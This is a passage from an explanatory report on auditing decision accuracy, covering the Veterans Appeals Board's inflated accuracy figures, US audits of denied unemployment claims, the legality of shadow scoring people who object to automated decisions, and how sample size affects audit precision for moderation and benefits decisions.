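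The Board used the same reviews to report that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. According to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, the reviewers found inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. Differences in who appealed can't explain that gap, because both figures cover the same cases. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had called error-free, the court still reversed them or sent them back three-quarters of the time. That figure depends on who appealed, so it is not an error rate for all of the Board's decisions.

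Much of the difference came from the definition of an error. Curda explains that reviewers counted only "undebatable" errors, and most of the review team and its chief had to agree on each one. In 2022, the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals process, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The Board put the margin of error on such yearly figures at about 1.5 points, but that margin covers only chance differences in which drafts were sampled. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back all or part of over 80% of the cases it received.

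The court's figures don't reliably measure how often the Board reached the wrong result either. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back concerned how the Board had explained a decision, and a badly explained decision can have the right result. The two sides also agreed to send many cases back without a judge examining them.

Incentives also contributed. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that pursuing a high accuracy figure conflicted with correcting errors. In SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, co-author David Ames, who had run the review office, called the figure "an essentially arbitrary number".

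The same fault would seriously distort the combined estimate. If the platform's auditors recognised only one mistake in six, they would put the residual error rate at 0.9% and the overall rate at 5.8%, when the true overall rate is 10%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using more varied evaluators and regularly replacing the test cases, though they don't expect this to remove every shared blind spot. A platform could also send some audited removals to an outside dispute body and compare the verdicts. People whose performance is judged by the result should not choose the sample size or decide what counts as an error.

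### Audits of denied unemployment claims

A US programme comes close to this design. Since August 2001, states have audited random samples of denied unemployment claims, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Each state samples about 150 denials a year for each of three reasons: too little past earnings, how the job ended, and other conditions such as not looking for work. States select denials regardless of whether the claimant appealed, but investigators record any appeal and its result.

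*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, explains that the audits include new interviews and data collection, which let investigators find mistakes that re-reading the original file would miss. It reports that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over the previous ten years. In 2023, 11.26% of denials based on earnings were improper.

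The programme publishes two error rates. One includes every improper denial. The adjusted rate leaves out denials that the agency had already corrected or the claimant had already overturned on appeal. In the base example, the two rates would be 10% and 5%. Publishing both shows how often the first decision was wrong and how often the mistake had not been corrected.

The definition of an error matters here too, as California's results show. In 2023, auditors found some error in 97% of the state's earnings-based denials, but only 26% were improper. In most of the others, the denial was correct but the state had not followed the right procedure.

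The audits can also miss errors. In the 2024 data, investigators completed 56% of audits of earnings-based denials without interviewing the claimant, as they did 50% of audits of denials over how a job ended. They could still use employers' records and other sources, but a claimant who never saw the agency's letters may also miss the investigator's call. Investigators also judge cases by each state's own law and written policies, so they would not treat a decision as wrong merely because the policy was unfair.

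### Is shadow scoring lawful after an objection?

Shadow scoring a person who objected in advance creates a new prediction about them, even though they asked not to have one used. The law appears unsettled on whether this is allowed, and the answer probably depends on which right the person exercised.

If the person refused only a solely automated decision, the organisation has a good argument for still scoring the case with the model, provided the people deciding it can't see the score. The right concerns decisions with significant effects, and a hidden score has no effect on the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. That reasoning doesn't cover a score that stays hidden, because the people deciding the case can't draw on it.

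The organisation can also argue that it needs these cases to measure the model fairly. The ICO (2023) says in its guidance on fairness in AI that datasets should be accurate, complete and representative of their purpose. If people who object tend to belong to a group the model treats badly, leaving their cases out hides the problem.

The argument against running the model is stronger when the person objected to the processing of their data. Running a model on someone's file is processing whether or not anyone looks at the result. The organisation would have to stop unless it could show compelling grounds, and better statistics may not be enough when thousands of other cases are available. Under the same ICO guidance, organisations should collect only the personal data they need for a clear purpose. A stored score could also leak, or a later manager could decide to use it.

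If someone requests a human decision, the cautious course is to shadow score the case, tell people about the scoring, and strictly limit access to the score. If someone objects to processing, the organisation should not score the case unless it has first established compelling grounds. If the data are only restricted for a time, the organisation can return to the case when the restriction ends.

Where scoring is not allowed, the organisation can ask people to consent to a single measurement, separately from the request for human review and with no penalty for refusing. But the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the organisation can't assume their results represent everyone's.

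The organisation can also keep only aggregate counts, though in a very small group even a count may identify someone. Suppose 2% of applicants object, and the model is wrong about 10% of the others, counting mistakes in either direction. Even without scores for the objectors, the error rate for all applicants must be between 9.8% and 11.8%. If 20% objected, the range would be 8% to 28%, and the organisation would have a much stronger reason to ask for consent.

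### Cost and small populations

The audits mainly require auditors' time. If re-reviewing a post takes five minutes, 400 posts take about 33 hours. Investigating a benefit denial takes much longer. The U.S. Department of Labor's standard is to complete 85% of its denied claims audits within 90 days.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many audits. An organisation should therefore decide what it needs the figure for before choosing a sample size.

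| Uncontested removals audited | Margin, combined estimate | Margin, plain random audit of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.0 points | ±5.9 points |
| 400 | ±2.0 points | ±2.9 points |
| 1,600 | ±1.0 point | ±1.5 points |

The number of audits needed depends much more on the required precision than on the number of decisions, so a small language community needs almost as large a sample as a big one. The denied claims programme accordingly audits a similar number of cases in every state. In 2023, Georgia's 146 audited earnings-based denials represented about 14,000, and California's 134 represented about 157,000. To calculate a national rate, analysts weight each case by the number of denials it represents. For a state whose true rate is 11%, a sample of about 150 cases has a margin of error of roughly five points. The national sample of 7,469 has a margin below one point, but it can't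 show whether a particular state is doing badly.

An agency with only 200 adverse decisions a year can re-review them all. At the base rates, people would contest 19, leaving 181 to audit. If the agency audits 100 of those, the margin is about 2.7 points instead of 4.0, because the sample covers more than half of the group. A complete audit would remove sampling error for that year's decisions, but it would still be weak evidence about the next year, since a model with a long-run error rate of 10% could easily make 12 mistakes in one year and 28 in another.

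If auditors check 30 uncontested removals in one language and find no mistakes, the residual error rate could still be almost 10%. The platform can narrow this margin of error by combining several months of audits for that language, if the model and the rules have not changed much. Combining audits from different languages would also narrow it, but the result would be an average, which could hide the language with the most mistakes.
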